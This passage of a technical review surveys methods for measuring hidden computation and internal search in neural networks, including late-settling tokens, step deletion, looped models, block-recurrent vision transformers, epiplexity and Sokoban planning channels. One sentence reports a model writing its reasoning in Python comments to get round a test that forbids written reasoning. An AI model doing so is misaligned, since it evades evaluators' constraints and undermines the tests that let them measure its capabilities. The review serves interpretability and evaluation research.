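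A network may also reach the right answer at an intermediate layer but not output it. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, had the right answer at an intermediate layer for up to half of the ten-relationship stories, but at the last layer for only 10 percent. The unusual prompt format may explain part of the drop. Later layers in the chess network also sometimes override the right move. Measurements based only on the final answer can therefore miss computation that took place.

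A network can use many layers for a computation that doesn't need them in sequence. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only when the information extracted at one layer changes what the next layer extracts. Otherwise, a shallower, wider network could extract all of it at once. In the transformers it studies, altering the intermediate states changed which information later layers extracted, which is direct evidence that later steps depended on earlier ones. A search that uses one plan's result to choose the next plan would produce this kind of dependence, but so would following a chain of family relationships.

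### Tokens that settle late

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count the tokens for which late layers matter, instead of asking how many layers a whole answer needs. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the prediction after each layer is from the final one. A token settles at the first layer where this divergence falls to 0.5 or less. They call it a *deep-thinking token* if it settles in about the last 15 percent of layers, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the fraction of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

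Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question in four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation over 32 combinations of model and question set was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for response length. Individual correlations ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. With only five groups, a correlation ordinarily has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and 12 of the 32 do.

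These results show that the ratio helps predict accuracy, but not that it measures computation. If harder problems needed more late layers and models failed them more often, wrong answers should have higher ratios, but in most cases they had lower ones. For choosing among responses to competition problems, the ratio over the first 50 tokens worked about as well as the ratio over the full response (94.7 and 94.0 percent accuracy, respectively). Most of the written reasoning comes after those 50 tokens, so the ratio may partly detect a promising start.

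The mix of words also affects the ratio. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that function words such as "and" settle early, while content words, recalled facts and the results of reasoning settle later. A response full of equations can therefore have a higher ratio than a wordier response that took the same amount of computation.

All these layer measurements can give a shallow heuristic a high score. A network might apply a simple rule early but convert the result into a readable word only in the last few layers, so the logit lens would show the prediction settling late. Skipping a layer can also make a network fail because the later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the skipped layer did nothing important. A wide search, however, could score low. Behaviour B's parallel search has a serial depth of only 42, about half of what Redwood Research's formula gives for one layer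 of a large transformer, so depth alone would not force the search to spread over several layers.

### Predicting the next hidden state

*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) treats hidden states that are hard to predict from earlier ones as a sign of new computation. A network that has memorised a poem, for example, can recite it without working anything out, so its hidden states should be easy to predict.

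One method inserts an extra layer into the network. An encoder compresses each hidden state into a noisy code, which the upper layers must work from, while a predictor guesses the code using only the codes for earlier tokens. The score for a token is the information in its code that the predictor failed to predict. If the encoder picked one code with certainty and the predictor had given that code a probability of 1/8, the score would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The real codes are continuous, so the score is calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's and predictor's probability distributions. Training minimises this score along with the error in predicting the next token, which discourages the encoder from keeping information that has no later use.

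The test material came from *probabilistic automata*, small machines that move at random along labelled arrows between states and print each label. To predict the output of an unfamiliar automaton, a network has to infer the machine from examples. For a machine with n states and m arrows, using v symbols from a vocabulary of V, Herrmann and colleagues count

log₂ (V choose v) + m(2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

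bits of description. Four states, eight arrows and four symbols from a vocabulary of 16 take about 11 + 8 × (4 + 2) = 59 bits.

Networks trained on a mixture of tasks had high scores only when inferring new automata. Memorised sequences, familiar automata and random symbols all gave low scores, even though random symbols are the hardest to predict. Among 1,000 new automata, the correlation between score and description length was 0.37 after controlling for next-token error. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, unfamiliar literature and computer code scored higher than software licences, simple lists and shuffled words. But the difference was clearest when the extra layer came after layers 18 to 24, and Herrmann and colleagues chose those positions partly because they separated the tasks best. The correlation with the difficulty of mathematics problems was only 0.079, which accounts for less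 than 1 percent of the variation.

Herrmann and colleagues describe the method as detecting when a model is "thinking hard", but it measures information rather than the number of computational steps. If the extra layer kept only the robot's chosen direction, even a search through 1,024 plans would add no more than about two bits on average. The score also depends on the predictor. If the predictor were powerful enough to carry out the search itself, it could predict the result, and the method would measure no new information.

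The measure fails most clearly when a random sequence is repeated. The network has to pass the sequence through the extra layer to reproduce it later, so the score rises even though the network is only copying. Herrmann and colleagues demonstrate this problem themselves. Their measure is closer to the length of a program that the network assembles from its input than to that program's running time, and even as a measure of length, it includes material that a lookup table would store.

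### Deleting steps of written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can remove a step and check whether the answer changes. *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents this as a practical counterpart of logical depth, in a version where programs receive the problem as input.

This version has the same problem as measuring the depth of a single robot action. The sum of 32 whole numbers between −9 and 9 has only 577 possible values, so ten bits are enough to store it. Instructions for adding a list may well take more than ten bits, and then the shortest program just prints the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the model uses a reusable procedure instead of stored answers. This is reasonable for unfamiliar problems, but the depth is then a property of the procedure, not of the individual answer.

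Their measurable quantity is *Effective Logical Depth*. Let ρ(t) be the fraction of cases in which deleting step t turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For T steps,

ELD = c × (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(T)),

where c is an arbitrary scale. With c = 1, a four-step argument with deletion effects of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25 has an ELD of 1. The result depends on the *interface*, meaning what the model sees after the deletion and what it may write.

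Wang and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B to add lists of numbers and write the running total after each number. For comparison, they asked it for only the answer, or gave it the first few running totals and allowed no further steps.

| Numbers to add | Answer only | First four totals supplied | All totals written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | not applicable | 100% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 17.5% | 85.8% |
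| 16 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 75.0% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 57.6% |

The column for supplied totals covers only lists that the model had added correctly when writing every step. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as leveling off, then jumping sharply once the model may write as many steps as there are numbers. For 32 numbers, however, they give no accuracies between four steps and 32, so the rise could be gradual.

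Adding 32 numbers in pairs takes five rounds, and a forward pass in models of this kind allows thousands of dependent steps. The failures therefore do not show that the sums exceed the serial depth of a forward pass. The model seems not to have learned an accurate parallel method, though its architecture allows one.

For the deletion test, Wang and colleagues hid one running total and all those after it, then let the model continue. With 32 numbers, Llama was wrong 53 percent of the time when the hiding started at an early step, compared with 12 percent when it started at a late one. Starting early also leaves more additions to redo, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. With eight numbers, however, starting early led to fewer errors, 9 percent compared with 23 percent for starting late.

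We can estimate ELD roughly by multiplying the overall error rate by the number of steps and setting c to 1. For eight numbers, this gives 1.3 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models were adding the same kind of list, but Qwen recovered from deletions more often. ELD therefore measures fragility as well as dependence, and a model that always repaired the gap would have an ELD of zero however much work the repair took.

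A control experiment adds to the doubts. When the model could see the first few totals of a 32-number sum and continue writing freely, it was right only 1.5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the ban on further steps does not cause the low accuracy. But the result is hard to reconcile with the deletion test, in which Llama continued from a similarly early point and succeeded almost half the time.

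### Reading an answer off or working it out again

The interface matters most clearly on GSM8K, where Wang and colleagues used human-written solutions. Under *Extract*, the model saw the remaining steps without the question and had to read off the answer. Under *Repair*, it also saw the question and could solve the problem again. After the first three steps were removed, accuracy stayed at about 98 percent or higher under Extract but fell to 77 or 80 percent under Repair, depending on the style of the solution. These figures include only problems that the model had answered correctly with the full solution, and Extract also required the answer to appear in the remaining text.

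Extract is sometimes less robust than Repair. For solutions in the ordinary style, deleting only the fourth step reversed 46 percent of correct answers under Extract and 21 percent under Repair. The same step can therefore seem essential or redundant depending on how the model uses the text.

Much of the damage under Repair may come from the altered layout. In a separate test, deleting the first two steps lowered accuracy from 88.3 to 70.2 percent, while masking them and preserving their length and layout lowered it only to 83.0 percent. Wang and colleagues still consider missing computation the main cause, but the loss was about 70 percent smaller when the layout stayed the same.

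A model can also do the computation in text outside the measured steps. Qwen3-8B, asked to sum 32 numbers with two running totals visible, scored zero with its thinking mode off and 68.7 percent with it on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the thinking mode moves work into hidden states. But in thinking mode Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before the answer, so it may have done the extra work in that text.

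A related method cuts off the end of the reasoning rather than deleting steps. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a fixed line of reasoning off after each step, samples several answers from each cutoff, and finds the earliest cutoff that gives the highest accuracy. If a model writes 1,000 tokens but reaches its best accuracy after 400, its *overthinking ratio* is 60 percent. This method excludes padding at the end from the count, but it does not measure how much computation went into each of the first 400 tokens. An early cutoff could also mean the model worked out the answer internally before writing an explanation.

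### How many iterations an answer takes

Looped models make it easier to vary the amount of computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained one with 1.4 billion weights. On mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, it came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion weights that used the same amount of computation per answer, but the larger model remained better at general knowledge questions. This pattern is consistent with loops adding computation and weights holding stored results, though the split is unlikely to be that clean.

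Researchers can fix the number of loops in advance or let the model stop by itself. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) runs one family of models for one to four loops per token and other models for up to eight, with the weights unchanged. Changing only the loop count separates the effect of extra computation from that of extra training. The paper also uses a learned exit gate to stop the loops and records the average number of loops at different thresholds.

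If a model stops iterating once its answer no longer changes, the number of iterations measures how much computation it used on each input. *AdaLoop* (2026) applies this rule to visual puzzles, using a model trained with three iterations. Harder puzzles took more iterations on average in all three versions of the model, although neither the model nor the stopping rule had access to the difficulty labels. But an answer that has stopped changing can still change later. Some answers became correct only at the fourth iteration, one more than in training, and stayed correct through the sixth.

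*Looped Actor* (2026) comes closer to planning. Its agent plays Boxoban, a set of puzzles in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily trap one against a wall. The agent may run up to 16 loops before each move and learns to stop when its action probabilities settle. It stopped before the limit in more than 95 percent of games, with no loss of success compared with always using 16 loops. Fixing the number of loops at a lower value made it substantially worse. Some positions therefore need the extra loops, though most need fewer.

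*Looped Actor* measures difficulty by the number of box pushes left in the shortest solution. In games that the agent failed to solve, this number was not meaningfully related to the number of loops. Remaining pushes are an imperfect measure of how much search a position needs, since a long push down an empty corridor requires no choice between plans. The agent may also settle quickly on a bad move because it overlooked the alternatives.

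Some models can skip most of their extra computation and still solve almost as many problems. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reasons in hidden states and has adjustable effort levels. On the 400 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which ask for the rule behind a few coloured grids, the lowest setting used a third as much computation as the standard one and solved 111 puzzles instead of 118. At least for this model, nearly all the puzzles it could solve needed only the smaller amount.

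A slow heuristic can have as high a loop count as a search. For example, a rule that repeatedly averages neighbouring values may take many loops to settle without ever comparing two plans. The robot that hashes its door pattern 1,024 times would also need many loops if each loop performed only a few hashes. Conversely, a wide network could compare all its plans in one loop. Training that rewards early stopping may encourage such parallel methods, so a falling loop count does not necessarily mean less total work.

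### Problems solved without written reasoning

Another approach measures what a model can achieve when it has to answer immediately. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested language models on easy mathematics problems without chain of thought. The post expresses the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. This follows a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

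The method fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human time increases. A common form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a problem, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines. At t = h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a problem that takes a person twice as long as the horizon has a one-in-three chance.

By ryan_greenblatt's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in December 2025, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. If that trend had continued, the horizon would have been almost nine minutes a year later. The actual figure could be higher, since GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors.

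The minutes are also approximate, because ryan_greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rather than timing people. If every estimate were twice too long, the horizon would double and its growth rate would stay the same, but an error that affected hard problems more than easy ones could change both.

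Human time is also a poor unit of machine computation. A person may need minutes to add a long column of numbers that a suitable network could add in a few parallel rounds. A familiar problem may take a network almost no work because its weights contain the answer or a formula for it. A longer horizon shows that the model can do more without writing out its steps, but it doesn't show whether the model searches, recalls answers or has learned a better rule.

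Turning off a model's reasoning mode does not always stop it from reasoning in writing. Opus 4.5, for example, has used a Python tool to write out its reasoning in long comments, with code that only printed something trivial. A test that asks for an immediate answer has to prevent this. Some experiments put filler, such as a list of counting numbers, before the answer. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but hardly any extra serial depth. If the model performs better with filler, the cause could be the extra computation or the prompt signalling that the answer needs care.

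### What the five measurements respond to

The table compares the proxies by the kind of computation they follow, and by whether a shallow heuristic could score high.

| Proxy | Serial depth or total work | Whole network or single input | Could a shallow heuristic score high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer use and late-settling tokens | Part of serial depth | Single input, often averaged | Yes, if its answer becomes readable only in late layers |
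| Hidden-state prediction | Neither; new information | Each token of an input | Yes, for example when copying random text |
| Effective Logical Depth | Serial dependence between written steps | Average over inputs for one interface | Yes, if missing text easily disrupts it |
| Iterations until the answer settles | Serial depth, counted in loops | Single input | Yes, if it converges slowly |
| Time horizon without written reasoning | Neither directly; success within one pass | Whole network | Yes, if problems have shortcuts or familiar answers |

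Comparing easy and hard versions of the same task on one network removes some of these errors. For example, a network that always converts its answers into words in its top layers does so for both versions, so the difference between them is still informative. The experiments with family stories and visual puzzles use this design.

The kind of difficulty matters too, because longer family chains, longer sums and more remaining box pushes lengthen the solution, and even a procedure that follows a single path takes longer on them. A sharper test for search would keep the solution length fixed and vary the number of plausible alternatives. For the robot, that means adding tempting dead ends to the maze without moving the exit or changing the number of doors. A robot that compares routes one at a time should then compute more, while a wall-following rule would still take the same number of steps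 per decision.

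## Testing whether a network is a short program run many times

Each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so a network that does the same thing in ten layers stores the instructions ten times. A program could store them once and run them in a loop, which would take as many steps as the ten layers but have a description about a tenth as long. If sharing repeated instructions makes a network's description much shorter without reducing its running time, that suggests a short program with a long running time, like behaviour B's search. Behaviour C's stored table has no repeated instructions to merge. The reduction has to come from sharing instructions, because rounding every weight to fewer bits also shortens the description without reducing the arithmetic, but doesn't show that any step is repeated.

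### A vision transformer rebuilt from two blocks

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of repetition in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. They hypothesized that the layers of a trained network form a few consecutive phases, and that one block of weights, applied repeatedly, can replace all the layers in a phase.

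To find the phases, they measure how similar in direction each token's hidden states are after different layers, with 1 meaning the same direction. A method they call max-cut then divides the layers into k consecutive groups so that the sum of the groups' average internal similarities is as high as possible. Suppose a network has four layers, with a similarity of 0.9 between the first two, 0.9 between the last two and 0.3 between all other pairs. Counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself, two groups of two score 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9. Separating the first layer from the other three scores 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, so the method divides the network in the middle.

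Similar hidden states do not prove that the layers do the same thing. Jacobs and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the network in which each phase has only one block, shaped like an original layer and run repeatedly. The copy has to match the original's hidden states after every layer, so it cannot do all the work in one pass. Each block first trains separately on its own phase, taking some of its inputs from the original's hidden states and later using only its own output. The blocks then train together. Each block also receives the layer number, which a small extra network turns into scaling factors, so the block's computation varies slightly between passes. The extra network has about 40,000 weights, less than 1 percent of the block's total.

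In their main test, Jacobs and colleagues used the 12-layer ViT-B version of DINOv2, a family of image networks from Meta. Their two-block copy runs the first block seven times and the second five times. They compared the networks by training a simple output stage on top of each one to name the object in a photograph (ImageNet), label every pixel, and estimate distances.

| Network | Weights in the layers | Arithmetic per image | ImageNet accuracy | Pixel-labelling score | Distance error |
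|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 2 blocks | 14 million | same as ViT-B | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Copy, 3 blocks | 21 million | same as ViT-B | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Copy, 4 blocks | 28 million | same as ViT-B | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 85 million | – | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21 million | about a quarter | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Two blocks recover 96 percent of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recover 98 percent. These ratios understate the loss, since the two-block copy makes about a fifth more errors than the original. The comparison with ViT-S, in the last row of the table, is a more serious problem. ViT-S is an ordinary, narrower network with as many weights as the three-block copy, and it does about a quarter of the arithmetic. It is two points worse on ImageNet but better than all three copies at the other tasks. Repeating blocks therefore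 shortens the network's description without reducing its running time, but an ordinary network with a description of similar length gets comparable results in much less time.

Other experiments give mixed evidence that the phases are real. When Jacobs and colleagues replaced a layer of DINOv2 with another from the same phase, accuracy held up, but it collapsed when the replacement came from a different phase. Randomly skipping layers while training small networks made the layers more alike and the networks easier to copy. Networks that had begun to overfit their training images were harder to copy. But the copying method reproduced the hidden states of untrained networks even better than those of trained ones, so a good copy does not show that training produced a repeated procedure.

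### The bound on Levin complexity

Jacobs and colleagues use their hypothesis to derive an upper bound on Levin's Kt. They describe a program that stores the k blocks, the number of times to run each one, and a short routine for running them in order. If the original network f has ℓ layers and takes R steps, then

Kt(f) ≤ (bits needed for the k blocks) + O(k log ℓ) + log₂ R + O(1).

The second term covers the repeat counts. The last covers the routine and any constant factor in running time.

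The derivation is correct but assumes that the copy reproduces the original exactly. The trained copies do not, so the bound applies to the copies and not to DINOv2. Storing corrections for a copy's errors would fix this, but can take far more bits than the copy itself. Suppose a 2,000-bit program gave the right action for 98 percent of the robot's 1,048,576 patterns of doors. Recording which patterns it got wrong, and the right actions for them, would take about 180,000 bits.

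The derivation also assumes that a repeated block takes about as long to run as an original layer, which is true because they have the same shape. But running time hardly affects the bound. At 16 bits per weight, the layers of ViT-B take up about 1.4 billion bits and the two blocks about 230 million. Processing one image takes tens of billions of operations, which adds only about 35 bits. If every block took a thousand times as long, the bound would rise by ten bits. The result is therefore almost entirely about program length, and at 230 million bits the program is still long, though much shorter than the original.

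### Repetition without search

An image classifier can have this signature, though nobody claims it searches. When Jacobs and colleagues followed hidden states through a larger DINOv2 network, the states gradually turned towards a final direction, and images of the same class ended up near one another. When the team slightly changed a hidden state, later layers partly undid the change. This looks more like gradually refining one answer than comparing several. The robot that applies a hash function 1,024 times would also have the signature, and in its case the copy would be exact.

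The test can also miss a search. Behaviour B's search can score all 1,024 plans at the same time, using 1,024 copies of the scoring procedure within the same few layers. Sharing weights between layers would not merge those copies, so to find them we would have to look for groups of neurons that perform the same computation on different plans. Even a search that compares plans one after another might take several layers per plan, so that groups of layers repeat but single layers don't. Repetition is a reason to examine a network more closely, but the absence of repeated single layers rules out very little.

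### Other ways to estimate description length

Sharing blocks is one way to describe a network briefly. The others, like the block decomposition estimates, provide little information about running time, for different reasons.

Shaw and colleagues look for codes that are nearly as short as the shortest program. In their construction, the weights of a transformer act as an interpreter, and a string of learned input tokens holds the program. More layers allow the program to run for longer. If every layer has its own weights, the code's length grows with the time allowed. If the layers share weights, and the code also rounds them and uses only as many program tokens as it needs, its length exceeds the program's by little more than the logarithm of the memory allowed. Needing a thousand passes instead of ten then does not lengthen a program's code. These guarantees hold only up to a constant and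 for the best possible weights. Training did not find the 870-bit solution for parity, for instance. The code is short when the weights cluster tightly around a few values, but in a simpler test training merged the clusters into one, which may partly explain the failure.

Training usually includes *weight decay*, which keeps weights small by shrinking them slightly at every update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for some networks this penalty is closely related to program length. The theorem covers transformers that can loop without limit and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. For any function f that such a network can compute on every input,

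min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power p, the minimum is over networks that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Each non-zero weight adds at least one unit to the left-hand side. A program can describe the network by listing its N non-zero weights, and giving the position of each one takes about log₂ N bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights.

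The approximation is poor at ordinary sizes. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 units, but the construction in Musat's proof uses about 376,000 non-zero weights just to store the program. The theorem also concerns the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. It ignores running time because extra loops need no extra weights, so behaviours A and B would have nearly the same minimum. For residual networks without loops, Jacot's theorem relates a similar quantity to the size of a circuit, which grows with the amount of computation. Whether small weights favour less computation may therefore depend on whether the network can loop.

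*Prequential coding* measures how much a network learns during training. A sender encodes each batch of training data using the network's current predictions, and then the sender and receiver both train their copies of the network on that batch. The more accurate the predictions, the fewer bits the batch takes to send. To estimate the information in the finished network, researchers take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number needed to encode the same data using the network's final predictions. If encoding a billion tokens takes an average of 4 bits per token during training and 3 bits per token with the final network, the estimate is a billion bits, however many weights the network has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate is not a strict upper bound, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. A program of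 the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run in the time that training took.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the subtraction. Its method trains a student network on its own samples, which a teacher network selects. The code records only the teacher's selections. If the teacher selects a sample that the student produces one time in eight, recording that selection takes about three bits. If the two networks agree, it takes almost none. For language models trained with a near-optimal balance of size and data, the code takes about one bit per weight, compared with about four for rounding methods that preserve most of a model's performance. However, the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

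To recover a network from either code, the receiver has to repeat its training. By the usual estimate, training a network with N weights on D tokens takes 6ND operations, while running it takes 2N operations per token. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for training and two billion for each token afterwards. The code is a short program that runs for a very long time, but it spends nearly all of that time producing the weights. A network that stores the results of its training and then uses little computation to act can have as short a code as one that searches before every action.

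The *local learning coefficient*, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to perform as well as it does. Halving the acceptable increase in error shrinks the volume of nearby weights that still qualify by a factor of about 2^λ, where λ is the coefficient, so specifying the weights takes about λ more bits. Every setting of the weights takes the same number of operations to run, so the coefficient does not depend on running time. It also does not detect repetition between layers. If twelve layers do the same thing with separate weights, the coefficient counts all twelve, because each layer's weights have to be set precisely.

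### Limiting the observer's computation

Finzi and colleagues include time in the definition itself. Among the programs that can evaluate and generate data X within T steps, they take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with T steps can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, meaning whatever still looks random to that observer.

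Suppose the observer knows every pattern of doors and has to predict the robot's actions under behaviour B. With a limit of 2^35 steps, the best program is the 2,000-bit search. With a limit of 2^30, it is the imagined 5,000-bit set of rules. If the limit is too low for the rules, and no short program predicts the actions better than chance, the observer can do no better than treat all 2,097,152 bits as noise. Storing the table would take about as many bits, and under the definition ties go to the shorter program. As the limit rises, epiplexity goes from almost zero to 5,000 bits and then down to 2,000. For the robot that hashes its pattern of doors, such rules probably don't exist, and epiplexity would stay near zero until the limit allowed the whole calculation.

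Finzi and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in an experiment with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change according to a simple rule. Networks had to predict the row after 64 steps, either directly or by first writing out intermediate rows. With little computation available, the direct networks had the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose with the amount of computation, which is consistent with learning more rules about patterns that move along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that wrote out a row after every four steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Networks that wrote out fewer rows had no such advantage. In this experiment, a short, slow program replaced a longer, faster one, but the task was to simulate cells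 and did not involve comparing plans.

In another experiment, the network may have learned a procedure closer to search. It had to predict a row after four steps of a different rule without seeing h of the 32 starting cells. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells and discarded those that contradicted what it had seen so far. But networks of the same size learned the task for every h up to five, so the arithmetic per prediction stayed the same and only training took more computation.

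This distinction limits what epiplexity can show about a policy. In practice, Finzi and colleagues set a single limit on the total computation for training a network and using it on the data, because a limit on use alone could select a network that takes too much computation to train. But to find decisions that require a lot of computation, we need to separate training from use. Epiplexity is also a property of the data, and a particular network trained on that data may work quite differently from the best program.

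Chess shows how much the observer's time limit matters. Finzi and colleagues compare AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with the program that plays perfectly by searching every continuation. The perfect program is short, since the rules take only a few hundred bytes, but it would take impossibly long to run. AlphaZero's network chooses moves quickly but has tens of millions of weights. An observer with unlimited time would find hardly any structure in perfect chess, whereas one with a realistic limit would need a much longer program to play well.

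### Imitation by a cheaper network

Another way to investigate running time is *distillation*, which means training a second network to imitate the first. The block-sharing copies have as many layers as the original but fewer different weights. The complementary test uses a copy that does less computation, for example because it has fewer or narrower layers. If this copy gives nearly the same outputs, most of the original's arithmetic was unnecessary for the inputs tested. The chess policy trained on an engine's evaluations is a partial success of this kind, since it plays strongly without the engine's search but is still weaker than the engine.

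Success applies only to the inputs tested, and a high average can hide failures on the rare inputs that need a long search. For the robot, a better test would group door patterns by how many routes look promising and report agreement for each group. As with tic-tac-toe, the original network may also run a search the task does not need.

A failure to copy a network with a few shared blocks may only reflect the training method. In the experiments with shared blocks, the three-block copy reached an ImageNet accuracy of 3.9 percent when the blocks learned only from the original's hidden states. Letting the blocks learn from their own output raised accuracy to 72.7 percent, and further changes raised it to 83.0 percent.

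Researchers could make a shallow student's failure more informative by first training a student with the original's full depth, using the same data and method. If the full-depth student also fails, the training method is probably at fault. If it succeeds while shallower students fail, depth is a more plausible explanation, although there may still be a shallow solution that training cannot find. The control could also include a task with a known shallow solution, such as parity, to check whether the method finds it.

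Using both kinds of copying together comes closer to answering the original question. If a network can share its blocks with little loss, but many attempts to imitate it with less computation fail on the difficult inputs, it behaves as we would expect from a short program that needs its long running time. The vision network clearly shows only the first property, because ViT-S performs almost as well with much less computation. Even a network with both properties could be computing a long chain of hashes, so researchers would still have to look inside it for the plans.

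## Networks in which internal search has been looked for directly

Researchers have looked for plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, in the chess network Leela, and in language models that write rhymes or computer code. In the strongest studies, they altered what seemed to be the plan and checked whether the behaviour changed. These networks are therefore the closest we have to test cases with known answers for a measure of hidden computation.

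### What counts as evidence of search

A network with an internal search has three properties that researchers can test for:

- It represents at least two candidate actions or plans.
- It evaluates them, so that the consequences of a candidate affect how strongly the network favours it.
- The result of this comparison affects the action.

Researchers commonly test for representation with a *probe*, a simple formula trained to read some fact from the hidden states, such as a move the player will make later. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although writing even numbers takes no planning.

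In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded the next paragraph from a small language model's hidden state at a paragraph break. Their better method produced text about as close to the real paragraph as the text from a model that had seen only the paragraph's first five tokens. They count this as limited planning. The same caution applies to these longer texts, because a model can represent a topic it has settled on without having compared it with any other.

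Researchers test whether a network uses information in its hidden state by changing that state and observing the output. Showing that the network evaluates its options is harder, because it might represent two routes and take the more familiar one without computing where either leads. The best evidence comes from changing the consequences of one route, for example by blocking it, and tracing how the network's preference for that route falls.

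### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Like the random mazes for which Vendrov expected search, its levels have few regularities that a fixed rule could exploit. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC(3,3), a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a model of the rules or built-in search. Its three layers run three times before each move and keep their hidden states from one move to the next.

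The network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first view of a level ten times, which allowed 90 layers of computation in sequence instead of nine. Guez and colleagues took the improvement as one sign of planning, though extra time can also help a slow heuristic. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the future moves of the agent and the boxes from the hidden states, and changed the agent's behaviour by manipulating the representations the probes had found. The plans seemed to extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

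Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Each of the three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent future moves in this way, for the boxes, the agent or both. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others those ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

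To test whether the network needs these *path channels*, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing through probes.

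The network builds paths with *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that pass a high value from one square to the next along a path. The picture of the level first activates a few squares beside each box and target. Repeated passes then extend paths from these squares until they meet. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these values back along the path, which weakens it and allows another route to replace it.

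Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones. In one level, the network then kept the bad route and planned to push a box through the wall. They repeated the intervention on 512 levels, in cases where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

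If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active. The evidence of search is more complete for this network than for any other discussed here, because it has all three properties of a search: it represents alternative routes, obstacles weaken the routes they block, and the remaining route determines the moves.

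However, the network evaluates routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route, because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. It chose the shorter route when the longer one needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two. The network therefore usually takes short routes because they connect first, even though training penalised every step.

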